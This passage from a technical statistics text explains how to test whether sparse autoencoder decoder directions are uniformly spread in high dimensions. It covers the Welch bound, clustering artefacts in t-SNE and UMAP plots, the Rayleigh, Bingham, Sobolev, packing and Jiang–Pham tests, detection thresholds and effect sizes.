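Random directions are not the most evenly spread arrangement possible. With more directions than dimensions, some cosines have to differ from zero, and the Welch bound limits how small they can be on average. It came out of mobile telephony, where many users share a channel and their signals should overlap as little as possible, as *Asymptotic Frame Theory for Analog Coding* (2021) recounts. For n unit vectors in d dimensions, with n > d,

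$$\text{mean of } (u_i^\top u_j)^2 \text{ over distinct pairs} \;\ge\; \frac{n-d}{d(n-1)} .$$

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) gives a short proof. The matrix $\sum_i u_i u_i^\top$ has d eigenvalues, which add up to n because each vector has length one. The sum of all $n^2$ squared cosines equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues. For a fixed total, a sum of squares is smallest when all the terms are equal, so this sum is at least $d(n/d)^2 = n^2/d$. Subtracting the n cosines of vectors with themselves and dividing by n(n − 1) gives the bound. Equality holds exactly when all the eigenvalues are equal, in which case the vectors form a tight frame.

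In the running example, the bound on the mean squared cosine is 0.000373, while random directions average 1/d = 0.000434, about 16% more. The unequal eigenvalues of the Marchenko–Pastur law account for the whole difference. The effective dimension is about 2,304 for a random dictionary and 2,681 for a tight frame. Random variation is tiny compared with the difference in mean squared cosine, because averaging over 134 million pairs reduces the standard deviation of the mean under the null to only about 0.00000005.

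The lower bound on the average squared cosine also applies to the largest, which cannot be smaller than the average. *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (2009) presents bounding the largest cosine as Welch's original question. Here the largest absolute cosine must be at least 0.019, whereas in a random set it is about 0.12. It may be impossible to reach 0.019, but repulsion between directions could still bring the largest cosine well below 0.12.

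As in the earlier example of six clusters on a globe, directions can be equally spread along every axis and still be clustered. Borobia and colleagues give an extreme case, several copies of the same perpendicular axes, which meets the Welch bound exactly. Seven copies of 2,304 axes make 16,128 directions in 2,304 groups of seven identical vectors. Ehler and Galanis (2011), in *Frame theory in directional statistics*, found a milder case in photographs of small rods packed into a container. A standard measure of alignment, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.89 for rods lying in one direction and 0.10 for disordered rods. For rods lying in three roughly evenly spaced directions, it was only 0.15, close to the value for disordered rods despite the obvious pattern.

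Borobia and colleagues also compared real dictionaries with random ones by measuring the interference that remains when each feature's strength is read off with the best possible linear formula instead of its own direction. The Welch bound sets a minimum for this interference too, and random directions come within 0.05% of it. This interference is easy to confuse with the mean squared cosine, but the paper's observation that random directions reach the bound applies only to the interference. All 40 matrices they examined, 24 of them SAE decoders, were further from the bound, by 0.55% to 20%. SAEs trained on a randomly initialised copy of one small model came within 0.38% to 0.65%, closer than those trained on the real model in all ten layers compared. This suggests that the unevenness comes from what the model has learned and not from fitting an SAE, though the comparison covers only one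 pair of models, and dead latents may have affected the scores.

### Nearest neighbours and plots of noise

In the running example, a random direction and its nearest neighbour typically have a cosine of 0.082, which is 3.9 standard deviations above zero. For a pair picked in advance, that would give a p-value of about 0.00004. But the nearest neighbour is the closest of 16,383 candidates, so chance alone typically produces a cosine this high. The nearest neighbour is also only 4% closer than a typical direction, at a distance of 1.355 compared with 1.414.

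Two popular plotting methods, t-SNE and UMAP, magnify such differences. Both place high-dimensional points on a flat page and try to keep close neighbours together. For each point i, t-SNE gives every other point j an affinity

$$P_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \ne i}\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

and then looks for positions on the page that give similar affinities. The user sets the perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours each point should have, and the software adjusts $\sigma_i$ until the affinities match it. When all distances are nearly equal, $\sigma_i$ has to be very small before only a few neighbours stand out. At a perplexity of 30 in the running example, the nearest neighbour ends up with more than a million times the affinity of a typical direction, for being 4% closer.

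*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves t-SNE's affinities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the formula by the same factor. The points of a clearly clustered dataset can therefore be moved until they are almost equally far apart without changing the t-SNE plot, so any plot t-SNE can produce could also come from nearly equidistant points. Bergam and colleagues made several strikingly different plots from 200 equidistant points by changing the squared distances by no more than 1%. A clustered plot therefore cannot establish how strong the clustering is. Because they designed these changes deliberately, the result does not show that noise usually looks clustered.

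In a well-known demonstration, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, drew 500 points from a single normal distribution in 100 dimensions, which is close to a uniform distribution on a sphere. At a perplexity of 2, the t-SNE plot seems to show "dramatic clusters". At a perplexity of 30, the points look evenly spread, which is a fair picture of the data. UMAP also breaks this kind of data into many small groups when the number of neighbours is set very low. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, trace the effect to jumps in the mapping, where a small change in a point's position in the data moves it to a different place in the plot. They measured how sensitive each point is to such changes and recommend raising the perplexity until the number of highly sensitive points stops falling steeply.

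Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) argue in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* that t-SNE and UMAP plots of cells can be informative because they keep neighbours and known cell types together, even though they distort distances. This seems right, but cell data have real groups that biologists can check against labels. For a dictionary whose clustering is in doubt, a plot is better used to generate hypotheses. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses UMAP in this exploratory way on the decoder directions of a model that detects suicidal ideation.

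A plot can also hide structure. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), a study of models trained on gene activity, reports that UMAP plots of the decoder directions were structureless clouds. It attributes this to the directions being nearly perpendicular, with a mean cosine of 0.0007. In a dictionary the size of the running example, a mean of 0.0007 would be clear evidence of a shared direction, because the mean cosine has a standard deviation of only 0.0000018 under the uniform null.

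An analyst who wants to use a plot should draw several sets of random directions with the same n and d, plot them with the same settings, and mix the real plot in with them. If a colleague who has not seen the plots before cannot pick out the real one, its apparent clusters are no evidence against the null.

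## Tests based on the mean and the covariance

Under the uniform null, directions average to zero and have the same spread along every axis. The Rayleigh test checks the first property and the Bingham test checks the second. Both are quick to compute, and their null distributions are known when n and d are large. At the scale of the running example, they reject uniformity even for departures far too small to matter, so the size of a departure is usually more informative than its p-value. Both tests also miss some strongly clustered arrangements.

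### The Rayleigh test

The Rayleigh statistic is the squared mean resultant length multiplied by nd:

$$R = nd\,\lVert \bar u\rVert^2 = \frac{d}{n}\sum_{i,j=1}^{n} u_i^\top u_j .$$

If every direction leans slightly the same way, averaging the directions keeps that shared part while the random parts mostly cancel. The test can therefore detect a shared direction that is too weak to see in any single vector.

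For fixed d and large n, the null distribution follows from the central limit theorem. Each direction has mean zero and covariance $I/d$, so the vector $\sqrt{nd}\,\bar u$ has approximately d independent standard normal coordinates. R is the sum of their squares, so it approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, which has mean d and variance 2d. Ehler and Galanis quote a textbook correction that reduces the error of this approximation from order 1/n to order 1/n², but in the running example it changes R by less than 0.01.

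The fixed-d argument needs n to be much larger than d, and a dictionary with seven directions per dimension may not qualify. Paindaveine and Verdebout (2016), in *On high-dimensional sign tests*, proved that this doesn't matter. Let $\bar c$ be the mean cosine over distinct pairs. The standardised statistic

$$Z_R = \frac{R-d}{\sqrt{2d}} = (n-1)\sqrt{\frac d2}\;\bar c$$

approaches a standard normal variable as n and d both grow, however fast one grows relative to the other. They still recommend taking the cutoff from the chi-squared distribution, because in their simulations the normal cutoff rejected a true null too often. In the running example the difference is small. The chi-squared cutoff for R at the 0.05 level is 2,416.8 and the normal one is 2,415.7, which would raise the false positive rate from 5% to about 5.2%.

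Here $Z_R$ is about 556,000 times the mean cosine, so the test rejects when the mean cosine exceeds about 0.000003. At that threshold, the mean resultant length is 0.0080, compared with 0.0078 for a typical random dictionary.

### The Bingham test

The Bingham test uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ of the matrix $S = \frac dn \sum_i u_i u_i^\top$, which measure the spread along each principal axis and always average to one. The statistic adds up their squared deviations from one:

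$$B = \frac{n(d+2)}{2d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}(\lambda_k-1)^2 = \frac{d(d+2)}{2n}\sum_{i,j=1}^{n}\left\{(u_i^\top u_j)^2-\frac1d\right\}.$$

The second form shows that B depends only on squared cosines, so reversing any direction leaves it unchanged. The first form requires only one 2,304 × 2,304 matrix, so an analyst doesn't need to list all 134 million pairs.

For fixed d, the null distribution of B is approximately chi-squared with $\ell = (d-1)(d+2)/2$ degrees of freedom. This is the number of entries that can vary freely in a symmetric d × d matrix whose diagonal has a fixed sum. In the running example $\ell$ is 2,655,359, far more than the number of directions. Paindaveine and Verdebout nevertheless proved the same kind of normal limit as for the Rayleigh statistic. With $q$ for the mean squared cosine over distinct pairs,

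$$Z_B = \frac{B-\ell}{\sqrt{2\ell}} = \frac{n-1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{d+2}{d-1}}\;(dq-1) \approx \frac n2\,(dq-1).$$

The eigenvalues of a random dictionary are unequal, as the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts. Subtracting $\ell$ corrects for this, so $Z_B$ is near zero for such a dictionary. The factor $dq - 1$ is the relative excess of the mean squared cosine over its null value of $1/d$. In the running example, the test rejects when this excess is above 0.02%.

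Cutting, Paindaveine and Verdebout (2019) point out in *On the power of axial tests of uniformity on spheres* that, in fixed dimension, the Bingham test is optimal against the angular central Gaussian distribution, the model for anisotropy without separate clusters. An analyst should therefore expect the test to reject uniformity for any dictionary that uses some dimensions more than others.

These null distributions assume that the analyst has not subtracted an estimated mean. Centring removes what the Rayleigh test measures. Paindaveine and Verdebout cite work by Zou and colleagues showing that the Bingham test fails on centred observations in high dimension. An analyst who centres the data should therefore simulate the null distribution.

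### The Sobolev family

Both tests belong to a larger family. On a circle, any reasonable density is a constant plus waves that complete one cycle, two cycles, three cycles and so on. Spherical harmonics are the corresponding functions on a sphere, and their degree k corresponds to the number of cycles. The harmonics of degree 1 are the coordinates of $u$ and their combinations. Those of degree 2 include products of two coordinates and differences between squared coordinates. The number of independent harmonics of degree k is

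$$d_k = \binom{d+k-3}{d-2} + \binom{d+k-2}{d-2}.$$

In the running example this gives 2,304 harmonics of degree 1, 2,655,359 of degree 2 and about 2 billion of degree 3.

Under the uniform null every harmonic has an expected value of zero. A Sobolev test averages each harmonic over the data, squares the averages and adds them up, with a weight $v_k^2$ for each degree. The sum depends only on the cosines between pairs:

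$$\frac1n\sum_{i,j=1}^{n}\sum_{k\ge1} v_k^2\,h_k(u_i^\top u_j),$$

$$h_1(t)=dt,\qquad h_2(t)=\frac{d(d+2)}{2}\left(t^2-\frac1d\right),\qquad h_3(t)=\frac{d(d+4)}{6}\left\{(d+2)t^3-3t\right\}.$$

The functions $h_k$ are multiples of the Gegenbauer polynomials, for which García-Portugués and Verdebout give the general formula. For fixed d, the null distribution is that of a weighted sum of independent chi-squared variables with $d_1, d_2, \dots$ degrees of freedom. Putting all the weight on degree 1 gives the Rayleigh test, and putting it on degree 2 gives the Bingham test.

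A test that uses only some degrees cannot detect a departure that shows up only in the others. Harmonics of odd degree change sign when $u$ becomes $-u$, so they average to zero for any distribution in which a vector and its negative are equally likely. The Rayleigh test therefore has no power against a Watson distribution, however concentrated. The Bingham test cannot detect any distribution with equal spread along every axis. The six clusters on a globe in the earlier example form opposed pairs and have equal spread along every axis, so neither test detects them, and they first show up in degree 4. Real data can come close to such a pattern. In the photographs of rods by Ehler and Galanis, the Bingham test rejected uniformity at the 1% level for rods lying in one direction, but did not reject it at the 5% level for rods lying in three directions.

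The Bingham test can detect von Mises–Fisher alternatives when $\kappa$ is large enough, because a shared direction also increases the spread along its own axis, by about $\kappa^2/d^2$. García-Portugués and Verdebout write that the test cannot detect these alternatives, but that is true only of weak ones. In the running example, the Bingham test has about a 50% chance of rejecting at $\kappa = 40$, whereas the Rayleigh test has the same chance at $\kappa = 4$.

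A test that gives every degree some weight is consistent against all alternatives. *Omnibus Goodness-of-Fit Testing for Distributions on Stiefel Manifolds* (2026) describes one whose statistic is the average of $\exp(2\lambda\, u_i^\top u_j)$ over all pairs, minus its expected value. The analyst chooses λ, which in high dimension largely determines which degrees matter. Cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, so for small λ the exponential is almost linear and the test is almost the Rayleigh test. In the running example, the degree-2 part contributes about 1/4,600 as much variance as the degree-1 part when λ = 0.5, and half as much when λ = 24.

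### Parity blindness

Peter Jupp proposed in 2008 that the data should decide how many degrees to include. His test adds up degrees 1 to K with equal weights and chooses the K that maximises

$$S_K - (d_1+\dots+d_K)\log n ,$$

where $S_K$ is the sum and the second term is a penalty for complexity. For any fixed departure from uniformity, K eventually becomes large enough for the test to reject. Under the null, the choice settles on K = 1 as n grows.

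*Addressing parity blindness of data-driven Sobolev tests on the hypersphere* (Reverbel, 2026) showed that the selected K also converges to 1 under contiguous alternatives. These are departures from uniformity that shrink so quickly as n grows that no test's probability of detecting them approaches 1, though a good test still detects them more often than chance. With K = 1, Jupp's test is the Rayleigh test, so it cannot detect contiguous alternatives that give $u$ and $-u$ equal density. The Bingham test has power against many of these. In simulations on the ordinary sphere with 200, 500 and 1,500 points, the rejection rate of Jupp's test against such Watson alternatives fell as the sample grew.

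Reverbel's fix is to replace K with 2 whenever the procedure chooses 1, so that the test always uses at least two degrees. The modified test remains consistent and has power against Watson alternatives, though less than the Bingham test. It is also less powerful than Jupp's test against von Mises–Fisher alternatives, where the degree-2 part only adds noise.

These simulations were in three dimensions. In 2,304 dimensions, Jupp's procedure misses much stronger anisotropy, and the repaired test loses much more power against a shared direction. Jupp's procedure prefers K = 2 to K = 1 only if the Bingham statistic B exceeds $\ell \log n$, which is 9.7 times its null mean. This requires a mean squared cosine about 122% above 1/d, whereas the Bingham test rejects at 0.02% above. A strongly anisotropic dictionary with no shared direction could therefore pass Jupp's test. The repaired test detects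 the anisotropy, but its degree-2 part has 2,655,359 degrees of freedom, and the noise from that part obscures the degree-1 part. If there is no anisotropy, a shared direction must produce a mean cosine of about 0.0001 before the repaired test rejects, over thirty times the value at which the Rayleigh test rejects.

In high dimension, it is better to run the Rayleigh and Bingham tests separately, each at half the intended significance level. This raises their thresholds only slightly, to a mean cosine of 0.0000035 and an excess of 0.024% respectively, and shows whether the mean or the covariance led to the rejection.

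### Detection thresholds

How strong does a shared direction have to be before the Rayleigh test finds it? Under a von Mises–Fisher distribution with κ well below d, each direction has an average cosine of about κ/d with the centre. Two directions then have an average cosine of about $(\kappa/d)^2$ with each other, which gives

$$Z_R \approx \frac{n\kappa^2}{\sqrt2\,d^{3/2}} .$$

This is of order one when κ is of order $d^{3/4}/\sqrt n$, the detection threshold. Cutting, Paindaveine and Verdebout (2015), in *Testing uniformity on high-dimensional spheres against monotone rotationally symmetric alternatives*, proved that no test that treats all directions alike can achieve a better rate. For $\kappa = \tau d^{3/4}/\sqrt n$, the power at level α approaches

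$$1-\Phi\!\left(z_\alpha-\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and $z_\alpha$ the cutoff, 1.645 for a level of 0.05. In simulations with n and d between 30 and 400, the rejection rates closely followed this formula. A test based on the closest pair of directions does much worse, since it needs κ of order $d^{3/4}/(\log n)^{1/4}$ according to Pham (2026), in *Exact detection threshold of the packing test*.

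In the running example, $d^{3/4}/\sqrt n$ is 2.6, and the power reaches 95% at κ = 5.6. At that κ, the directions have an average cosine of 0.0024 with the centre, about a ninth of the typical size of the cosine between two random directions.

An analyst who can specify the suspected centre $\mu$ in advance can gain more power by rejecting when $\sqrt{nd}\;\bar u^\top\mu$ exceeds $z_\alpha$. This lowers the detection threshold for κ to order $\sqrt{d/n}$. In the running example, this test has 95% power at κ = 1.2, where the Rayleigh test would reject only about 7% of the time. The layer's mean activation would be a sensible candidate for $\mu$ if the analyst chooses it before looking at the directions.

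Similar reasoning applies to the Bingham test and the Watson distribution. When κ is well below d/2, the spread along the Watson axis exceeds 1/d by about $2\kappa/d^2$. The mean squared cosine then exceeds 1/d by the square of this amount, so

$$Z_B \approx \frac{2n\kappa^2}{d^3},$$

and the threshold is of order $d^{3/2}/\sqrt n$. The approximation requires this threshold to be well below d/2, which is the case when d is much smaller than n. The running example is near the edge of that range, since $d^{3/2}/\sqrt n$ is 864 and d/2 is 1,152. A better approximation for the spread along the axis is $1/(d-2\kappa)$. Using it gives the following values for 95% power:

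| Departure | Centre or axis known | Centre or axis unknown |
|---|---|---|
| von Mises–Fisher | κ = 1.2 | κ = 5.6 (Rayleigh) |
| Watson | κ = 42 | κ = 565 (Bingham) |

At κ = 565, the spread along the axis is almost twice what it would be if the directions were uniform. The Bingham test needs this much spread because it tests for unequal spread along all 2,304 axes at once, and random variation along the others obscures the excess along one. Cutting and colleagues show that the test's power against a single axis falls as the dimension grows, and suggest using the largest eigenvalue of S instead.

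In the running example, if the spread along one axis is 1.5 times normal, the Bingham test rejects only about 22% of the time. A test on the largest eigenvalue would almost always reject, because random-matrix theory predicts a largest eigenvalue of about 1.92, whereas for random directions it is 1.89 with a typical chance variation of only about 0.003. The Bingham test works better when many axes each have slightly too much or too little spread, so an analyst should decide beforehand which kind of anisotropy to look for.

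When d exceeds n, the Rayleigh threshold keeps the same formula, but the Bingham threshold changes. To detect clustering around an axis, the Bingham test needs the variance of the cosine with that axis to exceed 1/d by about $1/\sqrt{nd}$. This excess is larger than 1/d when there are fewer directions than dimensions, so the variance must be several times 1/d. The approximation $1/(d-2\kappa)$ for the variance becomes this large only when κ is close to d/2, and it gives a threshold of d/2 minus a term of order $\sqrt{dn}$. When κ is above d/2, the typical cosine with the axis under the Watson distribution no longer shrinks as the dimension grows.

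An analyst may test only a subset of a dictionary, such as 500 latents with labels related to mathematics. With 500 directions, the κ needed for 95% power rises from 5.6 to 32 for the Rayleigh test and from 565 to about 975 for the Bingham test. At a κ of 975, the spread along the axis is more than six times normal. The tests can therefore fail to reject uniformity even when the directions are considerably anisotropic.

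### Effect sizes

Tests on a full dictionary usually have the opposite problem, because they are almost certain to reject the null hypothesis. If the geometry stays the same, $Z_R$ and $Z_B$ both grow in proportion to n. The mean cosine and the mean squared cosine do not grow with n, so they can be used to compare dictionaries of different sizes.

The mean cosine $\bar c$ is an unbiased estimate of the squared length of the true mean, which measures the strength of the shared direction. The mean resultant length is biased upwards and is about 0.0078 even when there is no shared direction. In the study of gene-activity models mentioned earlier, the mean cosine was 0.0007. In a dictionary the size of the running example, this would put $Z_R$ at about 390. The effect would be real, but the shared direction would account for only 0.07% of a vector's squared length on average, so it would hardly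 affect the geometry.

For the covariance, the most readable effect size is the effective dimension, which is 1/q. Solving the formula for $Z_B$ gives

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac1q = d\left\{1+\frac{2Z_B}{n-1}\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{d+2}}\right\}^{-1} \approx \frac{d}{1+2Z_B/n}.$$

The effective dimension gets its name from the case where the directions are uniform within a k-dimensional subspace. The mean squared cosine is then 1/k, and the effective dimension is k. In the running example, which has 2,304 dimensions, the Bingham test rejects uniformity once the effective dimension falls below about 2,303.5. A drop of half a dimension is therefore statistically significant, even though it is too small to call clustering.

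A common alternative is the participation ratio, $(\sum_k\lambda_k)^2/\sum_k\lambda_k^2$, which is too small because it includes the cosine of each vector with itself. For uniform directions in the running example it would be about 2,020, so an analyst who compared it with the full dimension, 2,304, would wrongly infer a loss of 284 dimensions.

The standard deviations used so far are valid only under the null hypothesis, so they are not error bars for the effective dimension of a dictionary that departs from it. Comparing the effective dimension across several training runs gives a better idea of the uncertainty.

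### The frequent features of an open dictionary

In the early replication study of a one-layer model, for example, the dictionary describes a hidden layer with 2,048 units, so the cosines between random directions would have a mean of zero and a variance of 1/2,048, or about 0.0005. A reader of the study computed the cosines between the decoder vectors of the latents that fire on more than one in 10,000 tokens. These cosines had a mean of roughly 0.0026 and a variance of 0.002.

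The mean squared cosine is the variance plus the square of the mean, 0.002 + 0.000007. Its reciprocal gives an effective dimension of about 500 out of 2,048. We can rule out chance, because even if only 1,000 latents fired that often, $Z_R$ would be 83 and $Z_B$ about 1,550. The effect is also large, unlike the loss of half a dimension.

The kind of effect is much less clear, because at least three different arrangements have an effective dimension of about 500. The directions could lie almost entirely within a 500-dimensional subspace and be uniform there. A single axis could have 80 times its normal share of the spread, with the rest of the space nearly uniform. Or the latents could form about 320 equal clusters with random centres and a cosine of 0.7 within each cluster.

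The mean cosine is weak evidence for the 320 clusters, which would produce a mean of about 0.0022, close to the observed one. Adding a weak shared direction to either of the other arrangements would also produce a similar mean. Such a direction would not be surprising here, since this layer's activation function suppresses negative values. Telling these explanations apart requires the individual cosines or a null model that includes the anisotropy.

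### Repulsion and the lower tail

Both tests normally reject only for large values. If training spreads directions more evenly than chance, the mean squared cosine falls below 1/d and $Z_B$ becomes negative. The most even arrangement is a tight frame, which meets the Welch bound. All the eigenvalues of S then equal one, so B is exactly zero and

$$Z_B = \frac{0-\ell}{\sqrt{2\ell}} = -\sqrt{\frac{\ell}{2}} \approx -1150$$

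in the running example. A one-sided test would report a p-value of 1 for a dictionary more than a thousand standard deviations from the null. Even a dictionary whose mean squared cosine was only 1% of the way from the random value to the Welch bound would have a $Z_B$ of about −11.5. The remedy is a two-sided test, which rejects when $Z_B$ is below −1.96 or above 1.96. The same applies to the Rayleigh test, where an average of exactly zero gives $Z_R = -\sqrt{d/2}$, or about −34.

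A negative value still doesn't prove repulsion. The copied perpendicular axes described earlier form perfectly tight clusters, yet they give a $Z_B$ of about −1,150. If each axis and its negative are copied equally often, the directions average to zero and $Z_R$ is −34, so both statistics take their lowest possible values. Conversely, 8,192 random directions together with their exact opposites give a $Z_R$ of −34 but a $Z_B$ of +1,150, because squaring the cosines gives an opposed pair the same value as a duplicate pair.

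Anisotropy raises the mean squared cosine and even spacing lowers it, so in a dictionary with both, the effects can cancel, leaving $Z_B$ near zero and the effective dimension close to 2,304. An analyst should therefore check the eigenvalues and the closest pairs before calling a dictionary with these values uniform.

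## Tests based on pairwise angles and projections

The Rayleigh and Bingham tests use only the mean and mean square, respectively, of the 134 million pairwise cosines in the running example, so they can miss clusters that leave both unchanged. Other tests use the closest pair, the whole distribution of cosines, or the projections of the directions onto lines through the sphere's center. The most general of these compares the whole distribution of cosines with its exact null distribution, but it has little power to detect the small, tight clusters that are common in SAE dictionaries, so an analyst needs several tests.

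### The packing test

If directions cluster, the closest pair should be closer than chance allows. Using their laws for extreme angles, Cai and colleagues proposed rejecting the uniform null when the smallest angle Θ is too small, and called this the packing test. When n and d are both large and log n is at most of order $\sqrt d$, the statistic

$$P = d\cos^2\Theta - 4\log n + \log\log n$$

approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, the usual limit for the maximum of many random quantities:

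$$P(P \le y) \approx \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{4\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-(y+8\alpha^2)/2}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\log n}{\sqrt d}.$$

In the running example, α is 0.20, and the test rejects at the 0.05 level when the largest cosine exceeds 0.1277. Without the correction $8\alpha^2$, the cutoff would be only slightly higher, at 0.1282. The earlier cutoff of 0.130 was for the largest absolute cosine, but the signs of decoder directions are meaningful, so the test based on the largest signed cosine suits them better.

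The test can reject because of a single pair out of 134 million, but it does not use the other pairs. Cai and colleagues measured its power in two to five dimensions with 2,000 simulations per case. For normal vectors whose coordinates had a correlation of 0.9, the rejection rate rose from 10.75% in two dimensions to 99.45% in five. With a correlation of 0.5, it was only 18.25% in five dimensions. They also point out that the test does not check for gaps in the data. The test is especially weak against one broad shared direction. In the running example, Pham's threshold for κ in that case is about 190, compared with 2.6 for the Rayleigh test.

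The packing test will nearly always reject on a real dictionary, because one pair of near-duplicates is enough. Counting the positive cosines above several cutoffs is more informative. A random dictionary has about 101 pairs with a cosine above 0.10, half as many as when absolute cosines are counted. Listing the surplus pairs then shows whether they are isolated duplicates or belong to a group. For example, a group of 20 similar latents produces 190 close pairs.

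### Jiang and Pham's test, step by step

Cai and colleagues also suggested comparing the distribution of all the angles with its null distribution, but left the theory to future work. Jiang, who was one of them, later developed it with Pham. The test of Jiang and Pham (2025), in *Detecting non-uniform patterns on high-dimensional hyperspheres*, has five steps:

1. Compute the cosine of each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs.
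2. For every threshold t, find $\hat F(t)$, the share of the cosines that are at most t.
3. Find $m(t)$, the probability that two independent uniform directions have a cosine of at most t. This is exact: the cosine has the same distribution as 1 − 2U, where U follows a beta distribution with both parameters equal to (d − 1)/2.
4. Take the largest gap, $T = \max_t |\hat F(t) - m(t)|$.
5. Reject at the 0.05 level if $T > 1.36\sqrt2/\sqrt{n(n-1)}$.

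In the running example, the critical value is 0.00012, so the test rejects if the number of cosines below some threshold differs from the expected number by more than about 15,800.

With a critical value this small, the test should use the exact null distribution. The normal curve with variance 1/d looks identical to it on a plot, but in 2,304 dimensions the two distribution functions differ by up to 0.00006, which is half the critical value.

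### Why the cosines identify uniformity

Jiang and Pham proved that if the cosine between two independent draws from a distribution has the same distribution as it would under uniformity, then the draws themselves are uniformly distributed. Keeping only the cosines therefore loses no information for the purpose of testing uniformity. The theorem does not require a density, so it also covers directions that all lie in a subspace.

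Their proof uses the Lebesgue differentiation theorem, but the result also follows from spherical harmonics. For two independent draws, the expected value of $h_k(u_1^\top u_2)$ is the sum of the squared averages of all suitably scaled harmonics of degree k. If the cosines have their null distribution, this expected value is zero for every k. Every harmonic then averages to zero, which happens only under the uniform distribution.

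The six clusters on a globe show how this helps. If the clusters are tight enough to treat as points, two random members have a cosine of 1 with probability 1/6, −1 with probability 1/6, and 0 with probability 2/3. Under uniformity in three dimensions, all cosines from −1 to 1 are equally likely. Both distributions have mean 0 and mean square 1/3, so the Rayleigh and Bingham tests cannot distinguish the clusters from uniformity. But the share of cosines below zero is 1/6 for the clusters and 1/2 under uniformity, a gap of 1/3.

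### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov limit and the role of independence

The critical value comes from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares a sample of independent numbers with a known distribution. Its limit is the largest absolute height of a Brownian bridge, a random path that starts and ends at zero. Jiang and Pham proved that the same limit holds here:

$$P\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{n(n-1)}2}\;T > x\right) \to 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(-1)^{k+1}e^{-2k^2x^2}.$$

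At x = 1.36, the right-hand side is 0.05.

This is surprising because the 134 million cosines come from only 16,384 directions. Under the null, though, the cosines are pairwise independent in any dimension, and the remaining dependence among them weakens as the dimension grows. The limit holds as n and d both grow, whatever their relative rates. In a fixed dimension the limit is different and has no convenient formula, so the analyst has to simulate it.

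Dependence between directions can easily make the test reject even when each direction is uniform by itself. Suppose a dictionary contains 8,192 independent uniform directions and one copy of each. Every cosine between different originals now appears four times, so random deviations in $\hat F$ are twice as large as they would be for 16,384 independent directions. By the formula above, this would make the test reject about 75% of the time, even without counting the 8,192 copied pairs. Repulsion between directions can also cause a rejection, as in the earlier example of four directions at right angles. A rejection is therefore evidence against the combination of uniformity and independence, and with decoder directions from a single training run, the analyst cannot tell which of the two failed.

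### How sensitive the test is

Jiang and Pham measure a distribution's distance from uniformity by the largest gap between the distribution functions of the cosine under the two distributions. Their test detects any departure whose distance is large compared with 1/n, and they proved that no test can reliably detect all departures at a distance of a small multiple of 1/n. Their test therefore has the best possible rate. No earlier high-dimensional test achieves this rate for all three of a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a Watson distribution and a uniform distribution on a subspace.

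A test with the best rate can still be considerably weaker than a specialized one. For a von Mises–Fisher distribution with $\kappa = \tau d^{3/4}/\sqrt n$, the limit of the scaled statistic is

$$\max_t\left|B_t - \frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt2}\,\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(t))\right|,$$

where $B_t$ is the Brownian bridge, φ the standard normal density and Φ its distribution function. Considering only t = 1/2 gives a lower bound on the power. In the running example, the power is at least 95% at κ = 7.2, compared with κ = 5.6 for the Rayleigh test, so an analyst loses little by using the general test.

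The loss of power is larger for anisotropy. For a Watson distribution or a subspace, the shift in the formula becomes $\frac{\tau}{2\sqrt2}\,\Phi^{-1}(t)\,\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(t))$, with a different definition of τ for each, and the Bingham test has power $1-\Phi(z_\alpha-\tau/2)$. When the Bingham test reaches 95% power, Jiang and Pham's test has asymptotic power of at most 55%. For a single Watson axis in the running example, the same kind of bound guarantees 95% power only from about κ = 740, where the spread along the axis is 2.8 times normal. The Bingham test needs κ = 565, where the spread is about twice normal. These figures are approximate because the Watson theorem also assumes that d is much larger than $n^{2/3}$, and here it is only 3.6 times as large.

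Jiang and Pham compared the four tests in simulations with n = d = 80 for the von Mises–Fisher and subspace models, and n = 400 and d = 600 for the Watson model, where convergence seemed slow. They report that only their test had strong power in all three models. The Bingham test did not detect von Mises–Fisher alternatives near the detection threshold, the Rayleigh test did not detect subspaces or Watson distributions, and the packing test appeared to miss both von Mises–Fisher and Watson distributions. They found the Rayleigh test slightly more powerful than theirs against a shared direction, and the Bingham test slightly more powerful against a subspace, though the limit formula suggests that the Bingham test's advantage is larger. The simulations used far fewer directions than a dictionary contains, and their weak, smooth departures from uniformity bear little resemblance to a few groups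 of similar latents.

Jiang and Pham's test has a serious weakness in detecting small clusters. Suppose a dictionary is uniform except for one cluster whose members have a cosine of 0.7 with each other. The packing test detects the cluster once it has two members. The Bingham statistic reaches its cutoff with about eight members and the Rayleigh statistic with about 35. Jiang and Pham's test needs more than 100 members to have even odds of rejecting, and rejects with certainty only at about 180. Their statistic counts how many cosines lie above a threshold, regardless of how far above it they are. In the Bingham statistic, a cosine of 0.7 contributes over 1,000 times as much as a typical one, because its square is 0.49 instead of 1/2,304. T can therefore be non-significant even when dozens of directions point almost the same way.

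### A spherical design that defeats the older tests

Jiang and Pham constructed an example in which the Rayleigh, Bingham and packing tests all fail. In d dimensions, d + 1 points on the unit sphere can be arranged so that every two have a cosine of −1/d, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron in three dimensions. These points form a spherical 2-design, meaning that every polynomial of degree two or less has the same average over them as over the whole sphere. Jiang and Pham put a cap of angular radius 1/(4d) around each point and drew each direction from a randomly chosen cap.

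They took d to be much larger than n², so that two directions almost never come from the same cap. Nearly every cosine is then close to −1/d, which affects the tests as follows:

- The standardised Rayleigh statistic is about $-n/\sqrt{2d}$, which approaches zero. Zero is the most ordinary value it could take under the null.
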